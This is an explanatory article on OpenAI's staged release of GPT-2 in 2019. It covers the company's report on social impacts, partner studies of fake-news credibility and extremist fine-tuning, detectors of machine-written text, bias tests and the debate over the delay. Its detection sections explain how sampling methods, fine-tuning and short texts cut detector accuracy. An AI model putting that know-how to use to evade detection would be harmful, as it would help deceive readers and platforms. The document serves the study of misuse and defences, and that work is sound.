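# OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2 in stages: what it found, and whether the delay was justified

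## How GPT-2 was released in stages, and where the report came from

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. The company at first published only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. It released three bigger versions over the following months, ending with the full model on 5 November 2019. OpenAI staff and outside researchers wrote a report on what they learned from the delay, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and its second version came out with the full model. People still disagree about whether the delay was sensible caution or a fuss over a harmless program. The answer depends largely on what OpenAI held back, for how long, and why.

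### The model and its four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, its researchers followed links on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. In training, the model predicts the next word of a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual word, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve later predictions. These numbers are the model's parameters, and their values at the end of training are its weights. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, and GPT-2 came in four sizes: 124 million (124M), 355 million (355M), 774 million (774M) and about 1.5 billion (1.5B).

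To generate text, a person types an opening, called a prompt. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a rule called the sampling method picks one. The program adds that word to the text and repeats the process. One common sampling method, top-k, picks only from the few most likely words, which keeps the text from turning into nonsense.

The results were good for their time, though uneven. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more. On subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared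 with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for people.

OpenAI also mentioned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that it writes like them. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate a review with a chosen star rating. Anyone who wanted to flood a shop's pages with fake reviews could use the same method.

### Why a release is final

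Weights are computer files. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and pass it on without asking its maker, and usually without the maker knowing. A company that lets people use a model only through its own servers can cut off a user who misbehaves. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer do this, and deleting the original files doesn't remove the copies. Miles Brundage, then on OpenAI's policy team, said on the day of the announcement that trained systems are easy to copy and that this bears on how a laboratory should release them. He was speaking in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*.

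Publishing a model too early is therefore harder to correct than publishing it too late. A laboratory that waits too long may lose some research and annoy some colleagues, but it can still publish the model, while a release can't be undone. Releasing the smallest model first is a way to try to learn from real use before releasing the largest. However, a few months without much misuse may only show that the small model was too weak to be worth misusing.

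### What OpenAI said in February 2019

The announcement named four misuses. People might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts for social media, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick the reader into giving up passwords or money). Human writers could already do all of this, but OpenAI was worried that machine-written text, like synthetic images, audio and video, makes fake content cheaper to produce. Brundage made a similar point about speed on the podcast, noting that GPT-2 wrote coherent samples faster than any person could.

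OpenAI held back the weights of the larger models, the training data and the training code. It published the smallest model, the code for sampling from it, and a technical paper on how GPT-2 worked. OpenAI acknowledged that a capable group with enough money could use the paper to build something similar. It claimed only that its choice would limit the number of organisations able to do this at first, and would give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. A fair assessment of the delay should judge it against this modest aim.

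OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. The comparison is loose, because no software fix could stop people from believing fake articles. The extra time had to go into study, detection tools and public awareness instead. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but that AI researchers would eventually have to settle when to publish and when to hold back. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

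OpenAI's announcement did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though many people remember it that way. The phrase appeared in headlines, such as the *Independent*'s the following day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, The Next Web's critical account of the coverage, reports that OpenAI's representatives said they never meant journalists to think the model was known to be dangerous. They were unsure that it was safe, and they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

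Although the phrase came from the press, OpenAI's presentation of the model contributed a good deal to the impression behind it. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time), and The Next Web faulted it for mixing news of one model with a general argument about the ethics of release. OpenAI emphasized the risks deliberately. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told 80,000 Hours that it was as if the company had built a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil and had led its press campaign with the leak. Clark thought journalists found the risks of AI undercovered, and he hoped that giving them the subject would lead to a better discussion.

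Laboratories had withheld models and code before. On the podcast, Brundage said OpenAI's approach was new because it explicitly gave possible misuse as its reason and explained itself openly to start a debate. Researchers immediately disagreed about the decision. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but was not ready to say which choice was right.

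### From 124M to 1.5B

The February announcement contained no schedule for further releases. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update that May, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each step to study their properties and effects. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage, who went on to lead policy work at OpenAI, described the whole episode on X in 2025 as an incremental release with lessons shared at each step. That is a fair description of events from May onwards, but in February an outsider could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI might never publish the full model.

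| Size | First announced as | Weights published | What came with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 14 February 2019 | Technical paper and sampling code |
| 355M | 345M | May 2019 | Dataset of outputs from all four sizes |
| 774M | 762M | August 2019 | First version of the report; model-sharing agreement |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 5 November 2019 | Second version of the report; a detector |

Some articles from 2019 use the older labels. OpenAI had miscounted the parameters and later corrected the figures, but the models did not change.

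In May OpenAI explained why it thought the 355M model was safe enough to publish. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than with the smallest model but substantially lower than with the 1.5B model, and it believed many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355M one. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, what signs of use it had seen, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It gave no numbers or thresholds for any of these factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them. Outsiders could follow the reasoning but could not have used it to predict when OpenAI would release the next model.

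The dataset released with the 355M model addressed one problem caused by the delay. Researchers who wanted to recognise machine-written text needed examples from the strongest model, but OpenAI was withholding its weights. So OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, with and without top-k sampling, or some two million texts in all, together with part of the human-written training data for comparison. Researchers could use these to build and test a detector, a program that classifies a text as written by a person or by a model. They still could not fine-tune the large model or try it on new prompts.

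OpenAI released the 774M model in August, six months after the first release. It planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774M model, could change the plan. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had made their own copies of GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy.

When OpenAI released the 1.5B model in November, other organisations had already released larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this but continued with its sequence to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would help developers of future, more powerful models. It also expected the published weights to help people detect GPT-2's output, and it cited research by its partners at Cornell University that made it more willing to release the model. The date of the final release therefore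 reflected both a judgement about risk and a wish to complete the demonstration, so the nine-month delay is not a reliable measure of how long OpenAI thought the world needed to prepare.

### The report and its authors

The report's first author is Irene Solaiman, then a researcher at OpenAI. Her co-authors there included Brundage, Clark and Amanda Askell, who all worked on policy, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who had helped to build the model. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that Clark has since moved to Anthropic, a rival company. Brundage, Clark, Radford and Wu had also signed the February announcement, so the people who assessed the experiment were largely those who had designed it. They knew first-hand how the decisions were made, and they had an obvious interest in the experiment looking good.

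The report has two versions, which the public preprint record dates to 24 August and 13 November 2019, each some days after the release of the model it accompanied. The results from OpenAI's partners in the first version were only preliminary. For the second, Solaiman and colleagues updated the report to cover the 1.5B model and added two appendices, one from Middlebury and one from Cornell, in which partners described their own research at length.

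Four institutions had agreed to study the models, and OpenAI described the task of each in August:

- Cornell University was to study how susceptible people are to disinformation that language models write.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, was to explore how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon was to develop "bias probes", sets of tests for prejudice in the model's output.
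- The University of Texas at Austin was to study whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject, and whether a detector for one language model works on another.

The second version of the report has no appendix from the University of Oregon or the University of Texas at Austin. It relies mainly on OpenAI's own tests for bias and detection, so its outside evidence is strongest on persuasion and extremism.

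### What the partners signed

From May 2019, OpenAI gave partners the two largest models before releasing them publicly. Each partner first signed a model-sharing agreement, whose terms Solaiman and colleagues summarise in an appendix. Partners could use the model only for non-commercial purposes that OpenAI had approved. They had to report on their research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before publication. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could withhold on safety grounds alone. In August, OpenAI published the agreement so that other laboratories could adapt it.

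The agreement gave researchers real protection by letting OpenAI stop a paper only on safety grounds, and not because the results were embarrassing or undercut its case for release. But OpenAI judged what counted as a safety ground, which is hard to define for this subject. Readers need a detailed account of how to turn GPT-2 into a propaganda writer to decide whether the delay made sense, but a cautious laboratory might want to keep that account out of print. The clause therefore gave OpenAI the most control over findings on misuse, where outside evidence was most valuable.

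Until 5 November, OpenAI chose who studied the large models and for what purposes, and had the right to read the results before anyone else. Two facts are somewhat reassuring. The Middlebury team reported that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 for their own ends, and OpenAI put this near the top of its November announcement, although it was an awkward result for a company publishing the full model. Once the weights were public, anyone could also run the 1.5B model and check the partners' work without signing anything. Still, researchers from Cornell and Middlebury were co-authors of OpenAI's report, and their findings are best read as useful work by collaborators with expertise that OpenAI lacked, rather than as an independent audit.

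## What the report found

### How readers judged GPT-2's news stories

The partner study OpenAI cited as a reason to publish the largest model was a survey of readers. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of a group called Politiwatch, ran it in October 2019, less than three weeks before the final release. They wanted to know how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories when nobody had selected the best ones.

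OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models (355M, 774M and 1.5B). Every story started from the first sentence of the same *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished endings. Kreps and McCain recruited about 200 people per model through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10, so a reader who answered "somewhat" to all three questions gave a score of 7.

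Stories from the 355M model averaged 6.07 for credibility, those from the 774M model 6.72 and those from the 1.5B model 6.91. Readers therefore found the typical story from the largest model "somewhat" credible. Many could not follow its logic and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. One respondent noticed that a story from the 355M model had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Others saw errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The respondents were better educated than Americans in general, and Kreps and McCain thought this might have made them harder to fool. The survey did not include the original *Times* article, so the 6.91 cannot be compared with a score for human writing.

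The gap of 0.19 between the two largest models was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, but this doesn't show that the models were equally credible. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) later reported the survey together with two other experiments. The reliability statistics in its methods appendix imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With 200 readers per model, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about -0.2 to +0.6. The step from 355M to 774M was 0.65, so the survey was too small to rule out a second step nearly as large. Kreps and McCain expected the 0.19 gap to become significant with more respondents.

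OpenAI wrote that the result made it "more inclined to release" the 1.5B model, because the gain over the 774M model seemed low. This is a reasonable answer to the narrow question of whether to release the larger model when the 774M model was already public. Publishing it could only add whatever extra harm it made possible.

The same reasoning fails as a rule for a series of releases. Suppose a laboratory trains a series of models, each scoring 0.2 points higher than the last. A survey of this size would usually find no significant difference between consecutive models, so the laboratory could publish them all. After four steps, the score would be 0.8 points higher, about the difference between the 355M and 1.5B models, which Kreps and McCain found significant. A laboratory could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the first one it published, or by setting a maximum score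 in advance. OpenAI announced no such limit. It had also published the 774M model in August, two months before the survey, so the one large increase in credibility was not tested this way before release.

Kreps and McCain had first asked what a propagandist with time and good English could achieve. They generated batches of stories and kept the ones with the fewest language errors, factual errors and changes of subject. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged such stories credible, compared with 83% for the real *Times* article, and that this result made it more cautious about releasing models. According to the fuller results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, readers found hand-picked stories from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the *Times*.

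These results gave OpenAI no more reason than the October survey did to treat the 774M and 1.5B models differently. But they showed that with a human editor, both models could already match the newspaper they imitated. The editor mattered because GPT-2's output was so uneven. In the October survey, 19 of the 200 readers gave the 1.5B model's story full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the average doesn't show how good the best stories are, which is what matters to someone who throws away the weak ones.

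In another experiment, Kreps and colleagues tested whether stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration, rather than whether readers believed them. Participants read articles about immigration from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, or GPT-2's continuations of them. None of the stories changed their attitudes. This is somewhat reassuring, but Kreps and McCain warned against reading too much into it in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*. They wrote that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried in 2016 to entrench Americans' existing views. An experiment that measures only whether people change their minds would not detect whether such an effort had worked.

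### Who might misuse the model

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible wrongdoers into three tiers by their skill and resources:

- Low-skilled actors with few resources, who may have a political cause or may just be curious. An earlier example is the Twitter users who in 2016 got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.
- Moderately skilled programmers who can build a malicious product, such as a bot that fills forums with spam or fake news.
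- "Advanced persistent threats", a security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns, treating public discussion as an early sign of what people might be building in private. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage in February, and a small number of explicit plans. The talk had declined by mid-May. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI saw no sign that any of them had written code for a spam or phishing tool. Programmers had built and shared GPT-2 bots for Reddit and the chat service Discord, which malicious groups could have adapted, but OpenAI judged the immediate risk of a finished malicious product to be minimal. It concluded that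 the threat from less skilled actors was less urgent than it had thought in February.

The forum monitoring is decent evidence about amateurs who discuss their plans in public, but weak evidence about anyone else. It can't reveal a private chat group, a criminal business with no reason to advertise, or a bot whose posts pass as human. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They did not name the forums or give counts of what they found, so outsiders can't judge how wide the search was. Until November, the evidence also covered only the smaller models.

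OpenAI did not expect lack of skill to remain a barrier to misuse. In 2019, getting GPT-2 to write convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision. An easy interface could remove that obstacle, and Solaiman and colleagues pointed to two precedents: an app for making deepfakes, and LOIC, a simple tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They called this a substantial threat but could not say when it would arrive.

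Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested GPT-2's potential for misuse by fine-tuning it on the writings of four extremist movements. They found that each model's vocabulary and topics mostly matched its source. The text was ideologically consistent, though it sometimes switched sides, apparently because the source had set out an opponent's argument in order to answer it. The researchers did not test the text on readers, so they showed that an extremist group could produce propaganda this way, but not that the propaganda would win recruits.

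The Middlebury team also ran their output through GROVER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can also work as a detector. It caught only a small share of the fine-tuned text, though it labelled nearly all of the human text correctly. The team thought it could still be useful, because if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, experts would have good reason to suspect a language model.

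This holds only if the detector very rarely labels human texts as machine-written. If GROVER wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, a network of real people would also produce one flag in every hundred posts. The Middlebury team described its sample as small, and researchers can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1% with a small sample.

### How well programs could recognise the text

OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of words and learned which counts were typical of GPT-2. OpenAI tested it on an equal mix of human and synthetic text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, and the detector's accuracy fell from 88% for the 124M model to 74% for the 1.5B model.

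The sampling method mattered as much as size. On text from top-k sampling, which here chose each word from the 40 most likely, the same detector reached 97% accuracy for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Clark, Radford and Wu, in their notes on this detector, explained that text produced this way has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. This helps programs detect it, but Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which human judges found such text harder to spot than text from less restricted sampling. Someone who wants to fool both readers and programs therefore faces a trade-off.

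For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector recognised text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy and did better than a GPT-2 model of equal size trained for the same task. This result is relevant to the GROVER team's argument that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself.

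The 95% came with several conditions:

- The test texts were long, at 510 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), or roughly 350 English words. Accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, so many social media posts would be too short. For the simple detector, Clark and colleagues found accuracy about 15% lower on texts of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph.
- The detector had to train on the right samples. One version that OpenAI trained on top-k text was right about 99% of the time on similar text, but no better than chance when GPT-2 could choose from its whole vocabulary. Training on nucleus sampling, which chooses from a group of likely words that grows or shrinks with the model's certainty, worked well across all the methods OpenAI tried.
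- Fine-tuning the generator made detection harder. After OpenAI fine-tuned the largest model on Amazon reviews, the simple detector's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of that drop came from the reviews being shorter.

Adversaries control all three conditions, because they decide what to write, how to sample it and whether to fine-tune the model. OpenAI found that training the newer detector on a mix of sampling methods made it more robust, including on text from fine-tuned models, but defenders still have to guess what an adversary will do.

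Even a dependable 95% accuracy would be too low for most uses. Half the text in OpenAI's test sets was synthetic, but people write most of the posts on an ordinary website. If 1% of a million posts are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts, but it also wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human posts. Only about 16% of its flags are right. The next table repeats the calculation for better detectors.

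| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

This is why OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. A detector that is 99.9% accurate makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes as one that is 95% accurate. In November OpenAI accepted that its new detector was not accurate enough to use alone. It recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. It published the detector to help researchers, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

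The delay gave researchers time to build better detectors, but none was reliable enough for a website to depend on, and OpenAI knew this when it released the strongest model.

### What the bias tests covered

OpenAI also tested GPT-2's output for bias. Staff gave the model openings such as "The victim" or "God is", collected at least 100 continuations of each and sorted them by hand. GPT-2 usually described criminals as male. It tended to describe male victims as shot, beaten or stabbed, and female victims as suffering sexual or domestic violence. It most often described police suspects as white or black, and it linked God with Christianity. When staff entered a sentence in Bangla, much of the output was English or gibberish, though the 1.5B model produced rather more Bangla characters than the 774M model.

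These were first checks, as OpenAI acknowledged. One opening per topic is weak evidence, because a different wording might give a different result, as Solaiman and colleagues noted about the word "suspect". It is also unclear what an unbiased answer would be. For example, American police arrest more men than women, so the model's association of criminals with men partly matches arrest statistics. Researchers had no standard method for measuring bias in language models, and OpenAI asked others to help develop one.

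Apart from the change in languages, OpenAI found no significant difference in bias between the 774M and 1.5B models, so bias gave it little reason to withhold the larger model once the smaller one was public. Users needed a warning instead, and OpenAI provided one in a model card, a short document on the model's proper uses and known faults.

### OpenAI's conclusions and recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that they had seen good uses of GPT-2 and minimal evidence of planned misuse. They said this, along with research on detection and bias and the caution of other laboratories, had given OpenAI the confidence to publish the full model. The good uses included a program that completes code, a tool for correcting grammar, and text games. The report lists these applications without measuring how much anyone gained from them, so it does not really weigh benefits against risks.

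In their conclusion, Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that staged release would mainly affect actors of low and middling skill. They judged the most skilled groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI had acknowledged in February that a capable group could build a similar model without the weights. The delay was therefore least effective against the groups OpenAI worried about most. It could still have been useful against spammers and trolls, who are far more numerous, but OpenAI had found these same people talking about misuse without building anything.

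The report ends with three recommendations to AI researchers. The first is to develop frameworks for weighing the harms and benefits of publication. OpenAI had found it difficult to weigh these before a release, and had started a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other organisations.

The second is to build infrastructure that lets outsiders study a model's risks before its release. OpenAI had negotiated its sharing agreement with each partner separately, which was slow. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. They cautioned that every additional partner makes a leak or theft more likely, and that private sharing can shut out researchers who lack the computing power to train such models themselves.

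The third recommendation is that laboratories talk to each other about unpublished work. OpenAI had largely failed to find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2. Before the February announcement, it did not know whether or how soon another laboratory would publish something similar. A laboratory needs this information to decide how long to wait, because withholding a model achieves little once someone else has published an equally good one.

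## Three judgements of the delay

Most of the argument about the delay took place in the weeks after the February announcement, before OpenAI had gathered the evidence for its report. Outside researchers had only the technical paper, the smallest model, some sample texts and a list of OpenAI's worries. Some thought the delay was sound practice, and others thought it was overcautious or a bid for publicity. A third judgement is that OpenAI was right to worry but acted at the wrong time or in the wrong way. This view comes mainly from Jack Clark, who helped plan the release and reconsidered it five years later.

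### Caution when the risks are unknown

OpenAI's defenders first pointed to how little anyone knew about how people would use GPT-2. At a panel discussion covered in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019), Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones. Vincent's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reports that Brundage also called publishing the full model "irreversible". In an interview for The Verge, Clark cited deepfakes as a precedent. Developers had released face-swapping programs openly, and people soon used them to make pornography of others without their consent.

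A release is just as irreversible in November as in February, so irreversibility justifies waiting only if somebody can use the time. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued that no finite period of secrecy would lessen the risk, which would grow as powerful institutions built their own versions and few people understood the danger. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* expressed the hope that researchers would use the nine months to develop countermeasures, and that the public would learn to trust what it read a little less. Jeremy Howard, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, also saw value in a couple of months to prepare, since people rarely prepare for a technology until they can see it working. The research on detection and persuasion that followed suggests the time had some use, though not that nine months were necessary.

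Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in detail in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. During the American dispute over net neutrality, fake comments to the telecommunications regulator were detectable because they repeated almost the same formats. People can write more varied comments, but that takes time and money. Zelikman thought GPT-2 could produce endless short, varied comments on any article. The objection that GPT-2 became incoherent in long texts doesn't undermine his argument, because an online comment may be only a sentence or two.

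Delip Rao, a specialist in text generation, told Vincent that writing quality rarely holds wrongdoers back. People who make fake news mostly copy and paste, and spam filters also check signals such as a user's internet address and recent activity. The point about copying is weaker for astroturfing, where repeated wording exposes a campaign. The point about filters still applies, because each fake supporter needs a plausible account as well as a different comment.

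Zelikman also thought that AI researchers needed practice in debating release while the stakes were low, so that they would have some guidelines when a more dangerous model came. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, proposed in *OpenAI's GPT-2* a conference workshop and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before publishing. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the subject deserved a serious public conversation, but said that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one. He wrote this in a reply below his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), which Zeus News reposted with its comments. Rehearsing on a weak model also carries a risk, because people who decide that the first warning was a false alarm may ignore the next one.

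In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, first author on OpenAI's report, treated staged release as one of six levels of access to a model. The others are fully closed, use on the developer's website, use through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. She argued that every level involves a trade-off between limiting misuse and avoiding the concentration of power in a few organisations. On this view, delaying GPT-2 was a reasonable choice among several. Her scale also includes an option that OpenAI barely used in 2019, which was to let the public type prompts into the largest model on OpenAI's own servers while the company kept the weights.

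### A modest advance and an unproven danger

Lipton admired GPT-2's long samples but did not find them surprising. He expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding its version. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had already conceded this and wanted only a little time for discussion. Lipton answered that OpenAI had tried to address the problem but had not convincingly solved it.

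Zelikman thought the critics underrated the model. He cited LAMBADA, which tests how well a model uses a long passage to predict the next word. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, so lower is better. The best previous score that OpenAI reported was 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. Zelikman accepted that the method was not very new and that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power.

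These two positions are compatible. The lack of a new idea did not make GPT-2 any safer, because a fraudster cares about the quality of the text and not the originality of the method. But it did make the model easier to copy, which weakens the case for withholding it. Howard estimated that a copy would cost about $50,000 at the rental prices of the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so a copy would need about 80 processors for a month.

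A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford this, while a small university group might not, so the delay in effect held people back according to their budgets, whatever their intentions. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, made this central to her criticism. According to VentureBeat, she said the policy would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources, and do little to stop malicious groups from copying the model.

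OpenAI's defenders acknowledged some of these drawbacks. Zelikman quoted Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, who was sad about the tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2 but still thought the company had acted responsibly. Zelikman suggested lending the model to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research, much as OpenAI began to do in May. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, said this kind of limited sharing reduces the advantage large institutions gain from secrecy. But OpenAI had only four partners, so most academics still had no access.

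The critics had a stronger case when they asked for evidence of danger. EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks and nothing like a rigorous assessment. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, examined GPT-2's samples in an open letter published there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). In the most famous sample, about unicorns that speak English, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang also noticed that an absurd opening hides mistakes, because nonsense fits in with it. He wrote that none of the samples was good enough for a wrongdoer to use directly.

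Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had consulted outside experts, but conceded that it should have separated the risks of GPT-2 more clearly from those of text generators in general. His reply does not answer the critics' objection. A danger from future systems is a reason to start a discussion, but OpenAI still needed evidence about GPT-2 itself to justify withholding it. It began to collect that evidence only after the announcement, with the experiments on news stories and the fine-tuning on extremist texts.

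Some critics went further and questioned OpenAI's motives. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had been able to try the large model while no researcher he knew of had seen it, as The Next Web reported. Lowe admitted that outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI wanted influence and money, since a non-profit laboratory gains from press coverage. He trusted the people he knew there, and thought the questions OpenAI raised deserved an answer even if its motives were bad. Gardner's complaint doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. OpenAI could have let a few academics test the model under supervision in February at little extra risk, and those academics could have told journalists how often it failed.

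Zhang also argued that publication protects people. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin's censors erased his enemies from pictures at a time when few viewers suspected this was possible. Zhang expected readers to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

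Zelikman replied that people use pictures mostly to reinforce a written or spoken claim, so a loss of trust in writing would do more damage. He also saw problems with the ways websites and their users might adapt. Checking every user's identity would end anonymity, and trusting only friends of friends would create echo chambers. Longer posts would help only until the models improved. Another problem with Zhang's argument is that people can become sceptical without having the weights. They need to know what the model can do, and they had learned that from OpenAI's announcement and, to a large extent, from the headlines about it.

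Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the opposite titles of their essays suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman said he would probably favour a delay of some months if he believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the implications in that time. A fixed date would have let outsiders hold OpenAI to its word, but it would also have forced the company to ignore anything alarming it learned before then. OpenAI could have named a date and promised to publish its reasons if it missed the deadline.

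### The dispute of March 2025

OpenAI itself later described its caution as excessive. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) connects the delay with OpenAI's earlier belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all mental work at least as well as a person, would arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, a laboratory could learn little about AGI directly from earlier systems, and could only practise for it by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. By 2025 OpenAI expected gradual progress, in which each system helps to prepare for the next. It had therefore adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from their use and adjusting the safeguards.

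Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as replying that "none of it" was based on a belief in a sudden jump. Brundage said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

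The record from 2019 supports Brundage on the motive. None of the misuses that OpenAI listed in its announcement requires AGI. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) recalls that when the team looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors that anyone could build by making it larger. They were extending a trend, which is close to the opposite of expecting a sudden break. Clark wrote this nine months before the dispute, so he was not taking a side in it. OpenAI was right that GPT-2 had served partly as practice for stronger models, but this doesn't show that it expected a sudden break, because a laboratory can also practise for gradual progress.

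But Brundage's claim of complete consistency goes too far. In February OpenAI had not promised any further releases, and once the weights of one size were public, it could apply what it learned only to the next size. Still, the four sizes suited iterative deployment, which Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan works best with frequent releases and small changes. Each GPT-2 model had only two or three times as many parameters as the one before.

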